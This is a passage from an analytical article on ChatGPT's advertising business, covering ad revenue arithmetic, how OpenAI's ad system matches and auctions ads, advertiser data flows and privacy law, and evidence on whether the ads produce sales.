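| 2 million | $40 | $80,000 |
| 3 million | $25 | $75,000 |
| 4 million | $15 | $60,000 |

If OpenAI has only a million ads to sell, it can sell them all to the bank. To sell more, it has to lower its price to attract advertisers who value the ads less. Revenue still rises up to 2 million ads, because the second million brings in more than OpenAI loses on the discount. Beyond that, revenue falls, so OpenAI would earn more by leaving some ads unsold.

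Suppose three more language schools sign up, each willing to pay $25 per thousand impressions. OpenAI can sell 6 million impressions at that price and earn $150,000 a day. The price is less than half what the bank paid when it was alone, but revenue is two and a half times as high. Lowering the minimum commitment was supposed to have roughly this effect, by bringing in a great many advertisers who may value ads less than Target does.

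With a price drop from $60 to $25, OpenAI needs 2.4 times as many impressions to keep its revenue steady. Sensor Tower's estimate of a sevenfold rise within March would be nearly three times what is needed. In August, US users of the mobile app saw 163% more ads per hour than in April, according to the same Sensor Tower data.

That rise in ad load can't account for all of the revenue growth. Annualized ad revenue in late August was ten times its late-March level. OpenAI would have needed ten times as many impressions if the average price had stayed at $60, or twenty-four times as many if it had fallen to $25. Much of the difference must have come from showing ads to more people, including people in other countries. A jump in late March, before Sensor Tower's April baseline, could also explain some of it.

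### "Considerable room to grow"

The spokesperson told Reuters that the low share of people seeing ads left "considerable room to grow ad monetization within the existing user pool." If fewer than 20% of eligible users saw an ad each day, reaching all of them with the same price and number of ads per person would increase revenue a little over fivefold, to somewhat more than $500 million a year. Growth beyond that would require more ads per person, higher prices or more users. In its presentations to investors, OpenAI assumed it would have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, according to Axios.

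Even the fivefold increase depends on the conversations without ads being worth something to advertisers. OpenAI presumably started with the easiest matches, such as showing a meal kit ad to someone asking for dinner ideas. The remaining conversations included homework, computer code, personal troubles and topics where OpenAI's own rules barred ads. On average, these are surely worth less to advertisers than the conversations that already had ads.

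Six months after ads launched in ChatGPT, most commercial queries still had none, so there was plenty of room for more. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August that the search marketing firm SE Ranking had tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on only 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about the same share as in Google's AI Mode.

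OpenAI could also sell ads in places where a search engine would not. Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered ChatGPT ads would never have triggered an ad based on keywords, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026). OpenAI's system may be detecting needs that people haven't put into a search box, which would be good for the company, or it may be placing ads where nobody wants to buy anything. The 83% figure only measures where ads appeared, and advertisers need to know whether anyone bought something afterwards.

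Southern (2026) reported in September that ads appeared in 47% of US desktop chats about video games (*ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*). Some of the people in those chats were choosing a game to buy, but others probably wanted help getting past a level.

Eric Seufert, a mobile advertising analyst quoted by AdExchanger, thinks chatbots can show ads whether or not the user is shopping. When the user is shopping, the chatbot can match the ad to the topic, as a search engine does. Otherwise, it can use what advertisers know about that person's behavior elsewhere, as social networks do. This is plausible, but Facebook and Instagram charge much less for such ads than OpenAI's CPM of $60. If OpenAI filled the rest of its conversations at their CPM of $5 to $8, the remaining four-fifths of its audience would bring in much less than four times what the first fifth did.

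OpenAI also needed enough ads to fill those conversations. PPC Land interpreted the scarcity of ads in February as deliberate restraint, which would mean that OpenAI could show more whenever it chose. Agency executives said OpenAI was struggling to spend the ad budgets it already had, and they told Marketing Brew in late April that it was still working out how to increase the number of ads. Awan said it was being careful for the sake of users. Both explanations are probably true. With 600 advertisers, many of them in retail and travel, OpenAI doesn't have a suitable ad for most questions, however many ads it is willing to show.

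The price fell as the number of ads rose, but OpenAI's ad revenue can still grow if the price falls more slowly than impressions grow, as it did between March and August. The price may fall further. Rijo calculated that a click from ChatGPT would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google. At a 1% click-through rate, that is an effective CPM of $2.60, below even TikTok's, and OpenAI would need 23 times as many impressions as at launch to earn the same revenue. Better ad matching could raise the value of a click. So could new formats such as the carousel, which shows several products in one ad and made up about 23% of US desktop ads in the second half of August.

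As evidence that users would put up with more ads, OpenAI reported that people rarely dismissed ads and rated fewer than 7% of them as having low relevance, according to Campaign Asia. Those results are decent, but they came from a period when only a minority of users saw any ads, and those who did saw one to three a day. They are weak evidence of how people would react to an ad in every other conversation, especially since Free users can switch ads off or open a rival chatbot without them.

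## How an ad is matched to a conversation and what data it uses

OpenAI chooses which ad to show in ChatGPT by running the conversation through its own ad system, which identifies what the user wants, finds advertisers selling something suitable, and selects one. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive the conversation itself. It appears to have kept that promise so far, but an advertiser can still learn a fair amount from who clicks.

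### The system behind the March figure

OpenAI reached $100 million in annualized ad revenue with a fairly basic system that picked the most relevant of the matching ads. The ads ran on separate systems from the chat model, according to the help-center text in TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*.

Every advertiser had to enter the same $60 bid, so OpenAI must have chosen which ads to show mostly by relevance rather than price. The March figure therefore shows that brands would pay to appear in ChatGPT, but it provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI could run an auction.

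Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it’s currently borrowing* reported that OpenAI relied on Criteo to bring in advertisers while it hired people to build its own ad systems from scratch. The open jobs included an infrastructure engineer, a manager to lead the team, and a senior manager for ad revenue accounting.

In April, AI Beat (2026) summarized an analysis by someone outside OpenAI who had traced the ads from a web browser. The ads arrived over the same connection as ChatGPT's reply, mixed in with the tokens (fragments of words) that the model was producing. So the ad and the answer could come from separate systems and still reach the user's screen together.

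### From conversation to candidates

By October 2026 OpenAI had a much more elaborate system, which it described on 21 October in a post listed on its *Engineering* page as *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. The steps below follow EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), published the next day.

The system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers have no names. Three invented ones with names are enough to show the idea:

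| Text | Food | Travel | Hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: "I'm feeding twelve people on Saturday and have no time to shop" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ad for a meal kit | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Ad for a cooking holiday in Tuscany | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

A common way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Here, a similarity of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The user's message scores 0.97 with the meal kit and 0.56 with the holiday, so the meal kit is the closer match. (OpenAI may use a different measure, but the principle is the same.)

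Next, the system looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. With tens of thousands of advertisers, comparing every ad with every conversation would be slow. OpenAI uses approximate-neighbor indexes, which arrange similar ads near each other in advance so that the system can search only the areas likely to contain a match. This is much faster but sometimes misses the best match. The search queries presumably help with details that embeddings often miss, such as the model number of a camera.

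Advertisers can influence what the search finds by writing "context hints," which, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product may be relevant. The system considers these hints along with the ad's title, its text and the web page it leads to. Advertisers can't use a hint to require an exact phrase, as they can with a search engine keyword. A caterer's ad with the hint "office parties" may be shown in a conversation about a retirement lunch but left out of one about an office party.

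A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidates for the auction. OpenAI has post-trained this model, meaning it took a model that could already handle language and trained it further for this task. Having this step as well as the search is useful when a user's needs change. Suppose a user spends ten messages comparing hotels in Lisbon and then writes, "Great, I've booked the second one." The conversation's embedding probably still sits close to hotel ads, because most of the messages are about hotels. A language model can use the last message to nominate ads for something the user might want next, such as a restaurant or an airport transfer.

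*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a "custom LLM orchestrator" that interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs auctions. This seems to conflict with EconoTimes, which reported that an auction tool, not the model, determines placement and price. They could both be right if the model starts the auction and ordinary software calculates the result.

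The candidates also have to pass a series of checks. Some concern the ad itself, such as whether it is eligible, how relevant it is and how likely people are to engage with it. Others apply the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates, and manage budgets and pacing. (Pacing means spreading an advertiser's budget over the day so that it doesn't run out by breakfast.)

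After the auction, the system can still suppress the winning ad if it is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model from the one that answered the user writes a neutral introduction for each placement, and the ad appears below the reply.

ChatGPT replies without waiting for the ad system to find a match. If that system is slow or fails, the user gets an answer without an ad and OpenAI loses a sale. This limits how thorough the matching can be, because every extra check takes time. Keeping the two systems separate doesn't by itself prove that answers are independent of advertisers.

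Better matching technology doesn't guarantee relevant ads. Two months before OpenAI's post, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads were appearing beside unrelated topics. The ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate but performed poorly afterward. A system that optimizes for clicks can easily make this mistake, because a click doesn't show whether someone is curious or intends to buy.

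### One auction, worked through

OpenAI tells advertisers that it uses "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction." Advertisers set a maximum bid, either per thousand impressions or per click, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click.

Comparing per-click bids requires predicting how many people will click each ad. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a meal kit company and a caterer are competing for the same spot.

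| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Predicted click rate | Value per thousand impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal kit company | $4 | 1% | $40 |
| Caterer | $9 | 0.3% | $27 |

The last column shows the effective CPM at each advertiser's maximum bid. The caterer offers more than twice as much per click, but OpenAI expects its ad to get only three clicks per thousand showings, compared with ten for the meal kit ad. If we ignore relevance for now, the meal kit company wins.

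In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up. The meal kit company had to match $27 per thousand impressions, which comes to $2.70 a click at ten expected clicks per thousand. That is $1.30 less than its maximum bid, and it would still have paid $2.70 if it had bid $6.

This rule makes bidding simpler. If a click is worth $4 to the company, bidding $3 gains it nothing when it wins and could lose it a spot it wanted, while bidding $5 could leave it paying more than a click is worth. So it may as well bid $4. (The logic is cleanest when there is one spot to sell and the advertiser has plenty of money. Real advertisers have budgets to stretch over a month.)

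A second-price rule also makes prices depend on competition. If the caterer drops out and the next bid is worth $10 per thousand impressions, the meal kit company pays $1 a click. If OpenAI was already using such a rule in April, it could explain the uneven prices advertisers paid that month.

OpenAI hasn't published its formula for weighting by relevance, but a simple version multiplies each advertiser's value by a relevance score. If the user asked for someone to cook on Saturday, the caterer might score 1 and the meal kit 0.6. The meal kit's $40 then becomes $24, and the caterer wins with $27. The caterer pays $8 a click, which matches the meal kit's $24 over three expected clicks.

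In this example, OpenAI earns $24 per thousand impressions from the caterer instead of $27 from the meal kit company, giving up about 11% of the revenue to show the more relevant ad. How often it gives up revenue this way depends on how heavily it weights relevance, which nobody outside the company can see.

The result also depends on the click predictions, and a wrong one can cost OpenAI money. If relevance is again equal but the meal kit's true click rate is 0.5%, OpenAI gets five clicks at $2.70, or $13.50 per thousand impressions. With an accurate prediction, the meal kit would have been worth $20 per thousand impressions, and the caterer would have won at about $6.67 a click, earning OpenAI $20.

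Predicting purchases is harder, because they happen on someone else's website. An advertiser that runs a campaign for conversions but pays by the click relies on OpenAI to find people who will buy. To find them, OpenAI needs to know who bought something after seeing earlier ads, and only advertisers can provide that data.

In November, OpenAI gave advertisers another way to bid in its auction. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cited three people familiar with OpenAI's agreements with the two firms, whose software places ads on websites. Advertisers use that software to set budgets, enter bids and upload ads, while OpenAI's own system still controls the process.

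That arrangement has a privacy advantage over the usual way of selling ads on websites, where a site typically sends details about the page and the visitor to many potential bidders. If the bids come to OpenAI and the matching happens inside its system, OpenAI doesn't need to send the conversation to anyone else.

### What OpenAI uses to choose an ad

OpenAI always uses the current conversation to match ads. If the user has ad personalization on, it also uses what its guide vaguely calls "select signals from a user's broader ChatGPT experience." Akiyama (秋山, 2026), in *ChatGPT広告の「表・裏・その先」*, a blog post by a Japanese specialist in web measurement, lists past chats, memory (the facts ChatGPT keeps about a user from one chat to the next) and past contact with ads.

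Memory can make a large difference to which ad is chosen. Suppose a user asks for ideas for a week away in February. OpenAI might choose an ad for flights based on that conversation alone. If ChatGPT remembers that the user has a toddler and hates long journeys, OpenAI could choose an ad for a family resort two hours' drive away. The second ad is more useful but also a little more unsettling, because the user never mentioned the toddler that day.

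The rule against ads near sensitive topics covers the conversation in which the ad appears. If a user discusses a divorce on Monday and asks about apartments on Thursday, the apartment chat looks suitable for ads, but the rule doesn't determine whether the divorce chat can influence which ads appear there. OpenAI would need a second rule on which past chats its ad system may use for personalization.

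OpenAI's placement checks assess whether a conversation is appropriate for advertising and are meant to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable people, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). To do that, OpenAI has to run software on those people's conversations too, so ad-related software may process a chat about mental health even if no ads appear near it.

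In October, OpenAI began testing picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, which widens the range of conversations with ads (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Image requests can include many details about a person's home, family or plans, so they give the matching system more data.

Outsiders can study the results of the matching but can't observe the process itself. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyzes on a large scale who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. The browser analysis that AI Beat summarized found no sign of profiling across sessions. However, a browser receives only the finished ad, so if OpenAI uses earlier chats to choose ads on its own servers, this kind of analysis can't observe it.

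### What advertisers get and what they send back

OpenAI gives advertisers aggregate figures on impressions, clicks, spending, click-through rate, average prices and conversions. It says advertisers don't get users' chats, chat history, memories or personal details.

Advertisers can also add tracking tags to the web addresses in their ads. These tags are static, so everyone who clicks the same ad arrives with the same tag. An advertiser can use a tag such as "potluck-campaign" to see which ad brought a visitor, but the tag doesn't include the visitor's name or anything they typed.

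AI Beat also noted that OpenAI stores ad images on its own servers, which helps users because their browsers don't contact the advertiser until they click. If the images came from the advertiser's server, the advertiser would learn a user's IP address as soon as the ad appeared.

Much more personal information flows in the other direction, from advertisers to OpenAI, by several routes.

The first tool is the Pixel, JavaScript code that a business puts on its website. When a visitor buys something or signs up, the code reports the event to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Ads* page for developers says businesses can report standard events or define their own. According to the AI Beat summary, the merchant's site uses a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, that lets the code connect a purchase with an earlier click.

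With the Conversions API, the business sends the same sort of report from its own servers, which OpenAI describes as more reliable. Users can block browser code with an ad blocker or delete their cookies, but neither affects a message sent from the business's server to OpenAI's. Users therefore have far less control over this method.

In August, OpenAI listed custom audiences among the tools that help advertisers reach relevant customers. In online advertising generally, a business creates a custom audience by uploading a customer list, usually with the email addresses scrambled, and the advertising company looks for the same people among its users. The business can then aim ads at past customers or avoid spending money on them.

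By October, advertisers could send OpenAI conversion data from the systems they already used through Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced links with HubSpot, which makes software for managing customer records, and Shopify, which hosts online shops.

OpenAI uses the incoming data both to measure campaigns and to improve them. Suppose a user plans a move from Chicago to Denver in ChatGPT, sees an ad for a moving company and books it. If the company has installed the Pixel, the information is divided up like this:

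| Event | What OpenAI has | What the moving company has |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the move | The whole conversation | Nothing |
| ChatGPT shows the ad | A record that the ad appeared | One more impression in a total |
| The user clicks | A record of the click | A visitor who came from that ad |
| The user books | A report that a booking followed | The user's name, addresses and moving date |

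The advertiser gets the user's name because the user typed it into the booking form. OpenAI has the conversation and now also knows that it ended in a sale elsewhere online. Before February, ChatGPT had no ads, so OpenAI had no advertising reason to collect information about such sales.

### Does OpenAI keep conversations from advertisers?

OpenAI seems to be keeping its promise not to give advertisers transcripts of conversations. It has repeated the promise since January, and its reports and static tags are consistent with it. OpenAI also has a strong commercial reason to comply, because the conversations make its ads worth buying, and an advertiser who had them could use them to buy cheaper ads elsewhere. Outsiders can't rule out a breach, but the ad system is designed to work without sharing transcripts.

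OpenAI openly uses the conversation to pick the ad. John Battelle, who has written about the search business for decades, complained about this the day after the launch. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he paraphrased the company's position as a promise not to sell people's data combined with "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally."

"Lease" is a little unfair, because advertisers don't hold the data, even temporarily. They pay OpenAI to use it to target ads. But Battelle is right that the privacy promise doesn't restrict targeting. A user who reads that conversations stay private from advertisers could easily think that the conversations don't affect which ads appear.

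An advertiser can also infer things from a click. Suppose a language school runs an ad with the hint "moving to Germany for work" and sends everyone who clicks to a page that no other ad uses. With invented numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

| Conversation | Impressions | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About moving to Germany | 7,000 | 1.5% | 105 |
| About something else | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 |

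Of the 120 people who click, 105 (88%) were talking about moving to Germany. The school can therefore guess fairly reliably what a visitor's conversation was about, even though OpenAI has shared nothing. If the visitor leaves an email address to get a free lesson, the school can link a name to that guess, which might be of great interest to the visitor's employer.

The guess is less reliable when ads are poorly matched to conversations. If the ad had appeared in 3,000 conversations about Germany and 7,000 about other things, with the same click rates, the figure would be 45 out of 80, or 56%. The mismatched ads that MediaPost wrote about therefore protect users slightly, though OpenAI surely didn't intend this.

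Search engines have had this problem for years, because a shop that buys ads on the phrase "engagement rings" knows what people who click them searched for. ChatGPT could make it worse because people explain much more in a conversation than in a search box. OpenAI's refusal to guarantee exact matches helps somewhat. Broad hints also help, since an advertiser learns less from a click on an ad for "travel" than from one on an ad for "traveling alone after a breakup."

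The inference is strongest if an advertiser can combine a narrow hint with a short customer list. If a gym aims an ad about canceling memberships at 50 named customers and sees one of them log in after clicking, it learns something about that customer that the totals in OpenAI's reports would not show. A minimum size for custom audiences would make this harder.

Two of OpenAI's newer projects make the promise harder to keep. One is Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September. After clicking an ad, the user can chat with an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks) sponsored by the business. Most people would expect the business to see what they tell its agent, but they would probably not expect the agent to have access to what they told ChatGPT before the click. When the test expands, it will be important to check whether any of that earlier chat is shared with the agent.

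The other is a pilot with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that brands pay to check where their ads appear. On an ordinary website they can look at the page, but in ChatGPT the equivalent is a private conversation. OpenAI therefore has to give them more limited information, such as a category label, or run their checks inside its own systems. OpenAI's promise is about advertisers, which these firms are not. Sharing a label such as "cooking" would be harmless, but sharing a sample of real chats, even with the names removed, would break the spirit of the promise, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

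### Controls, countries and the law

When users turn off ad personalization, OpenAI stops using their past chats and memory for ads. It still uses the current conversation, so someone who asks about mattresses can expect a mattress ad. The only way to avoid that is to get rid of ads altogether.

OpenAI said in August that its use of the wider ChatGPT history also depends on the user's country and settings, but it didn't list the countries. Three days after ads reached Japan in June, Akiyama wrote that the controls were available only to Free and Go users in the United States during the test. That may have come from outdated help text from OpenAI. If it was accurate, Japanese users either had no personalized ads yet or couldn't turn personalization off. Being unable to turn it off would have contradicted OpenAI's principle of choice and control.

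By October the ads were running in 89 countries, so OpenAI has to comply with many privacy laws. European law probably explains at least some of the differences. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object at any time to a company's use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. The GDPR is even stricter about data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, all of which people discuss with ChatGPT. To personalize ads from old conversations, a company has to exclude such data or have a legal basis for using it, usually explicit consent.

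European rules also generally require a website to get a visitor's consent before setting an advertising cookie. Both the shop and OpenAI have to deal with this requirement when the shop uses the Pixel.

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so the rules depend largely on the state. California lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for ads that follow them between websites. A shop that passes along customer information can't rely on OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, because that promise doesn't cover the shop's own sharing. Its customers may have a right to refuse even if they have never used ChatGPT.

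An older California law may cost advertisers more. The state passed the California Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967 to stop wiretapping, and lawyers now use it for class actions over tracking code on websites, on the theory that the code lets an outside company listen in on what a visitor does there. The marketing newsletter CMO TLDR puts the damages at $5,000 per violation in *OpenAI, The Trade Desk, and the Rewiring of the Ad Tech Stack*.

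These suits concern tracking code in general, and the newsletter doesn't connect them with ChatGPT's Pixel, but the Pixel does the same kind of job. If a florist spends $200 on ChatGPT ads and installs the Pixel, and 500 Californians visit the site, a claim for one violation each would come to $2.5 million. The florist would need a lawyer even though a court might well dismiss the claim.

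## What advertisers got for their money

By late March more than 600 advertisers had bought ads in the ChatGPT test. OpenAI's statement to Reuters covered interest and spending but contained no evidence that the ads had sold anything. Its reports to advertisers included only impressions and clicks, not the sales figures needed to show results.

The claim about interest is the weakest. The Keyword took the "nearly 80%" of small and medium-sized businesses as a sign that demand went well beyond big brands, but it didn't say whom OpenAI had asked either. That figure would be unremarkable among businesses that had already contacted OpenAI's sales team, but very surprising in a random sample of American businesses. Expressing interest didn't commit them to spending anything, and few could have afforded the minimum commitment in March. Some of the interest was real, because by August OpenAI called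 smaller businesses "a material share of the business," though it didn't give the share.

The count of 600 companies is firmer because they had agreed to pay. But a brand that had spent $2,500 counts the same as one that had spent $200,000, and after six weeks hardly any of the companies could have finished a campaign, judged the results and bought another.

### Attributed sales and incremental sales

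Attribution means crediting a sale to an ad according to a fixed rule. ChatGPT uses last-touch attribution, which credits the last ad the buyer interacted with, according to the agency Top Growth Marketing. The advertiser chooses whether a click counts for 7, 14 or 30 days, and can also count people who saw the ad without clicking and bought within a day. Choosing a longer period changes only the report, so an advertiser can raise its attributed sales without selling anything more.

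Incremental sales are sales that would not have happened without the ad. An advertiser measures them by withholding the ad from a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's purchases with everyone else's.

The two measures can differ enormously. Suppose a well-known shoe shop spends $10,000 on ChatGPT ads, and its average order is $100. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group with ads | Group without ads |
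|---|---|---|
| People | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Ad spending | $10,000 | $0 |
| Clicks on the ad | 5,000 | 0 |
| Orders from people who clicked | 300 | 0 |
| All orders | 2,020 | 2,000 |

The attribution report credits the ads with 300 orders worth $30,000, a return of $3 for every dollar spent. The comparison between groups shows only 20 extra orders, worth $2,000, a return of 20 cents per dollar spent. Those 20 could be luck, because two groups of this size would often differ by 60 orders even if nobody had seen an ad.

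About 280 of the 300 buyers were going to buy anyway. They might have been asking ChatGPT what size to order from that shop when its ad appeared, and clicked because it was convenient. Bidding software that targets likely buyers can make the problem worse, since the most likely buyers include people who have already decided to buy.

Attribution can also undercount the sales an ad produces. If someone sees an ad in ChatGPT, ignores it, and two days later searches Google for the brand and buys, Google gets the credit. Hila Gil-Dotan, the marketing chief of Natural Intelligence, which runs the comparison sites BestMoney and Top10, made this complaint to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions*. Her slogan was "lift, not last click," where lift means the incremental effect. She added that no one tells a company how often ChatGPT recommended it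 in an answer, although she thinks those unpaid mentions usually shape the decision. According to her, an advertiser appears in the answer only about 5% of the time. In those cases, the ad can be credited with a sale that the recommendation caused.

### Low click rates, compared with what?

The most quoted click-through rate in March, 0.91%, came from a single advertiser. According to Campaign Asia's *'Still finding its feet'*, that advertiser was a client of Adthena, and the 6.4% rate used for comparison was a benchmark for Google search ads in the client's sector. The Keyword then reported both numbers as if they described the whole test.

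Similarweb's broader data showed even lower rates. In May it put the overall click-through rate at 0.68%, with 1% for the top quarter and 1.57% for the best brands, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026). Similarweb reported 0.50% in a separate analysis. It was pleased with the May figures because it compared them with the rate for display ads, the banners on ordinary websites, which is about 0.35%. Search Engine Land also considered this a strong start, though it called ChatGPT "a promising test channel, not a proven one."

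The comparison with search is a bit unfair, because search users usually have to click a result to get any further, whereas ChatGPT users already have an answer. Similarweb found that 65.3% of sessions continue after an ad appears. Some of those users may have noticed the ad and remembered the brand.

Early ChatGPT advertisers got about twice the click-through rate of display ads but paid about three times as much per click. At the launch CPM of $60, a click-through rate of 0.68% works out to $8.82 a click. Google's display ads come to $2.95 a click, based on Gupta Media's average CPM of $10.33 and a click-through rate of 0.35%. Paying by the click removed much of this problem from May onward, but it didn't make the clicks more likely to lead to a sale. In *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, Osmundson (2026) warned advertisers in November that cheap clicks and Google benchmarks can both mislead,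 and suggested that they judge by sales and qualified leads.

### Agencies with nothing to show their clients

Executives at two agencies said they couldn't prove that the ads had done anything measurable for their clients, according to a report by The Information. Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026) quoted the report three days before OpenAI announced the $100 million pace. Buyers were still placing orders by phone, email and spreadsheet. Sam Huston of the agency DEPT complained that the way OpenAI served ads lacked transparency, according to EMARKETER. The Keyword reported that a glitch in Ads Manager kept some advertisers from seeing their results.

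Better reports wouldn't have helped much at that stage, because the campaigns were too small. One large advertiser at Adthena had spent 3% of a $250,000 budget after several weeks, or $7,500. At a $60 CPM, that buys 125,000 impressions, which yield about 1,140 clicks at a click-through rate of 0.91%. If one visitor in a hundred bought something, the advertiser would have had 11 orders, too few to tell a good campaign from a bad one.

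The lack of proof in March that ChatGPT ads worked doesn't mean they failed. OpenAI's decision to run the test past April wasn't evidence of success either, because the company had trouble showing enough ads to spend the budgets it already had. Signed insertion orders would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published how many advertisers signed the ones it requested.

By early May OpenAI had launched the Pixel and the Conversions API, so advertisers could now connect ads with purchases. AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026) reported in June that some agencies were delighted. OpenAI then added bidding for conversions, which EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* described as an attempt to answer advertisers' concerns.

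The complaints then shifted to performance. In late August, a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion pace, agencies said on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) gave the example of Peter Jaffray of the Canadian agency Choice OMG, whose small campaign in Ontario and Alberta attracted no interested buyers, though he found the ads cheap. This evidence is weak, because people with a grievance are more likely to post and a small campaign can easily attract no buyers. But by August agencies had the tools to see sales, so missing data was a less convincing explanation for poor results.

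Advertisers still can't see which conversations their money went to, or the search queries OpenAI's system used to match ads to them. OpenAI has no plans for reports at that level, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). This is good for users' privacy, but a shop whose ads appear in conversations where nobody is likely to buy may notice poor sales and be unable to find the cause.

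### OpenAI's success stories

OpenAI in effect answered the August complaints with two examples. An online retailer got back three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and a technology partner found that more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

OpenAI named neither company and didn't explain how either had measured its result. The threefold return is presumably an attributed figure, like the one in the shoe shop example, where the true return was 20 cents. It also counts sales, not profit. A retailer that keeps 40 cents of every dollar after paying for the goods makes $1.20 on $3 of sales, slightly more than the $1 it spent on ads, while one that keeps 30 cents makes 90 cents and loses money. OpenAI also had tens of thousands of advertisers to choose from, and some of them would have had an excellent month even if the ads were poor on average.

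The figure for new customers is more encouraging than it looks, because people who have never visited a shop are less likely to have been going there anyway. But it describes traffic, so it can include people who left without becoming customers. Newsroom America's summary of OpenAI's October post gives a similar figure of 93% for Portland Leather and uses the word "visitors."

The October post named companies and gave more detail. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer or sign-up through ChatGPT than through its paid search ads overall, according to DV Rockerbox, a measurement firm. The comparison uses attributed results, and Rijo (2026) asked in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* whether early results like this one would come with disclosed methods. Without the number of sign-ups, nobody can tell whether the 15.3% difference is reliable or due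 to chance.

The only public result on incremental sales appears to come from the wellness brand Dose. WorkMagic, another measurement firm, found a statistically significant lift, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI is working with WorkMagic, Haus and Measured on geographic experiments, in which an advertiser runs ads in some regions but not others and compares sales. If WorkMagic tested Dose this way, the result is the best kind of evidence available and shows that ChatGPT ads can cause sales.

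A statistically significant lift doesn't show that the ads were worth buying. It means that the lift was unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI didn't say how large it was. If Dose spent $10,000 on ads and gained $4,000 in sales, the lift could be real even though the ads cost more than they brought in.

Geographic tests are also hard to run while ChatGPT ads make up so little of an advertiser's business. Natural Intelligence, for example, gets slightly more than 1% of its finance conversions from them. Sales in a region can easily vary by more than 1% from week to week by chance, so an effect of that size would be hard to detect unless the company ran a long test or sharply raised its spending.

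### Results across many shops

The largest independent dataset shows much worse results. Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management used online shops' sales records to compare visits from ChatGPT ads with visits from Google search ads. They had data on ads from 387 websites, 102 of them with complete revenue figures, according to the Frankfurt School's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). The records end on 22 August.

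| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
| Revenue per dollar of advertising | $0.52 | $3.40 |

The 6.6-fold gap in the last row combines differences in revenue per visit and price per click. Kaiser and Schulze measured revenue per visit directly and found that a ChatGPT visit brought in about 2.8 times less than a Google visit. For price, they assumed $1.72 a click for ChatGPT, which Rijo traced to the largest account whose costs are publicly known. Google's return of $3.40 per dollar implies about $0.72 a click. Revenue per visit is the more reliable figure because ChatGPT's return per dollar depends on the assumed price: an advertiser paying $3 a click would have got back only 30 cents per dollar, and one paying 50 cents would have got $1.78.

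Of the 102 advertisers, 82% recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. This may be due more to the small size of the campaigns than to how well the ads worked. If each advertiser had received 54 clicks, and each click had the average 0.37% chance of leading to a purchase, about 82% of them would have sold nothing. The real clicks were surely spread less evenly, but the figure is still compatible with many advertisers running very small trials.

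The comparison of paid visits is also not a randomized test of the ads. Kaiser and Schulze used OpenAI's country-by-country launch as a natural experiment, but to study how ads affected ChatGPT's unpaid referrals to shops. The comparison would miss anyone who saw an ad in ChatGPT and later reached the shop some other way. It probably also overstates the value of Google's ads, since many people who click a search ad have just typed the shop's name. The gap in incremental sales could therefore be narrower than 2.8 to 1.

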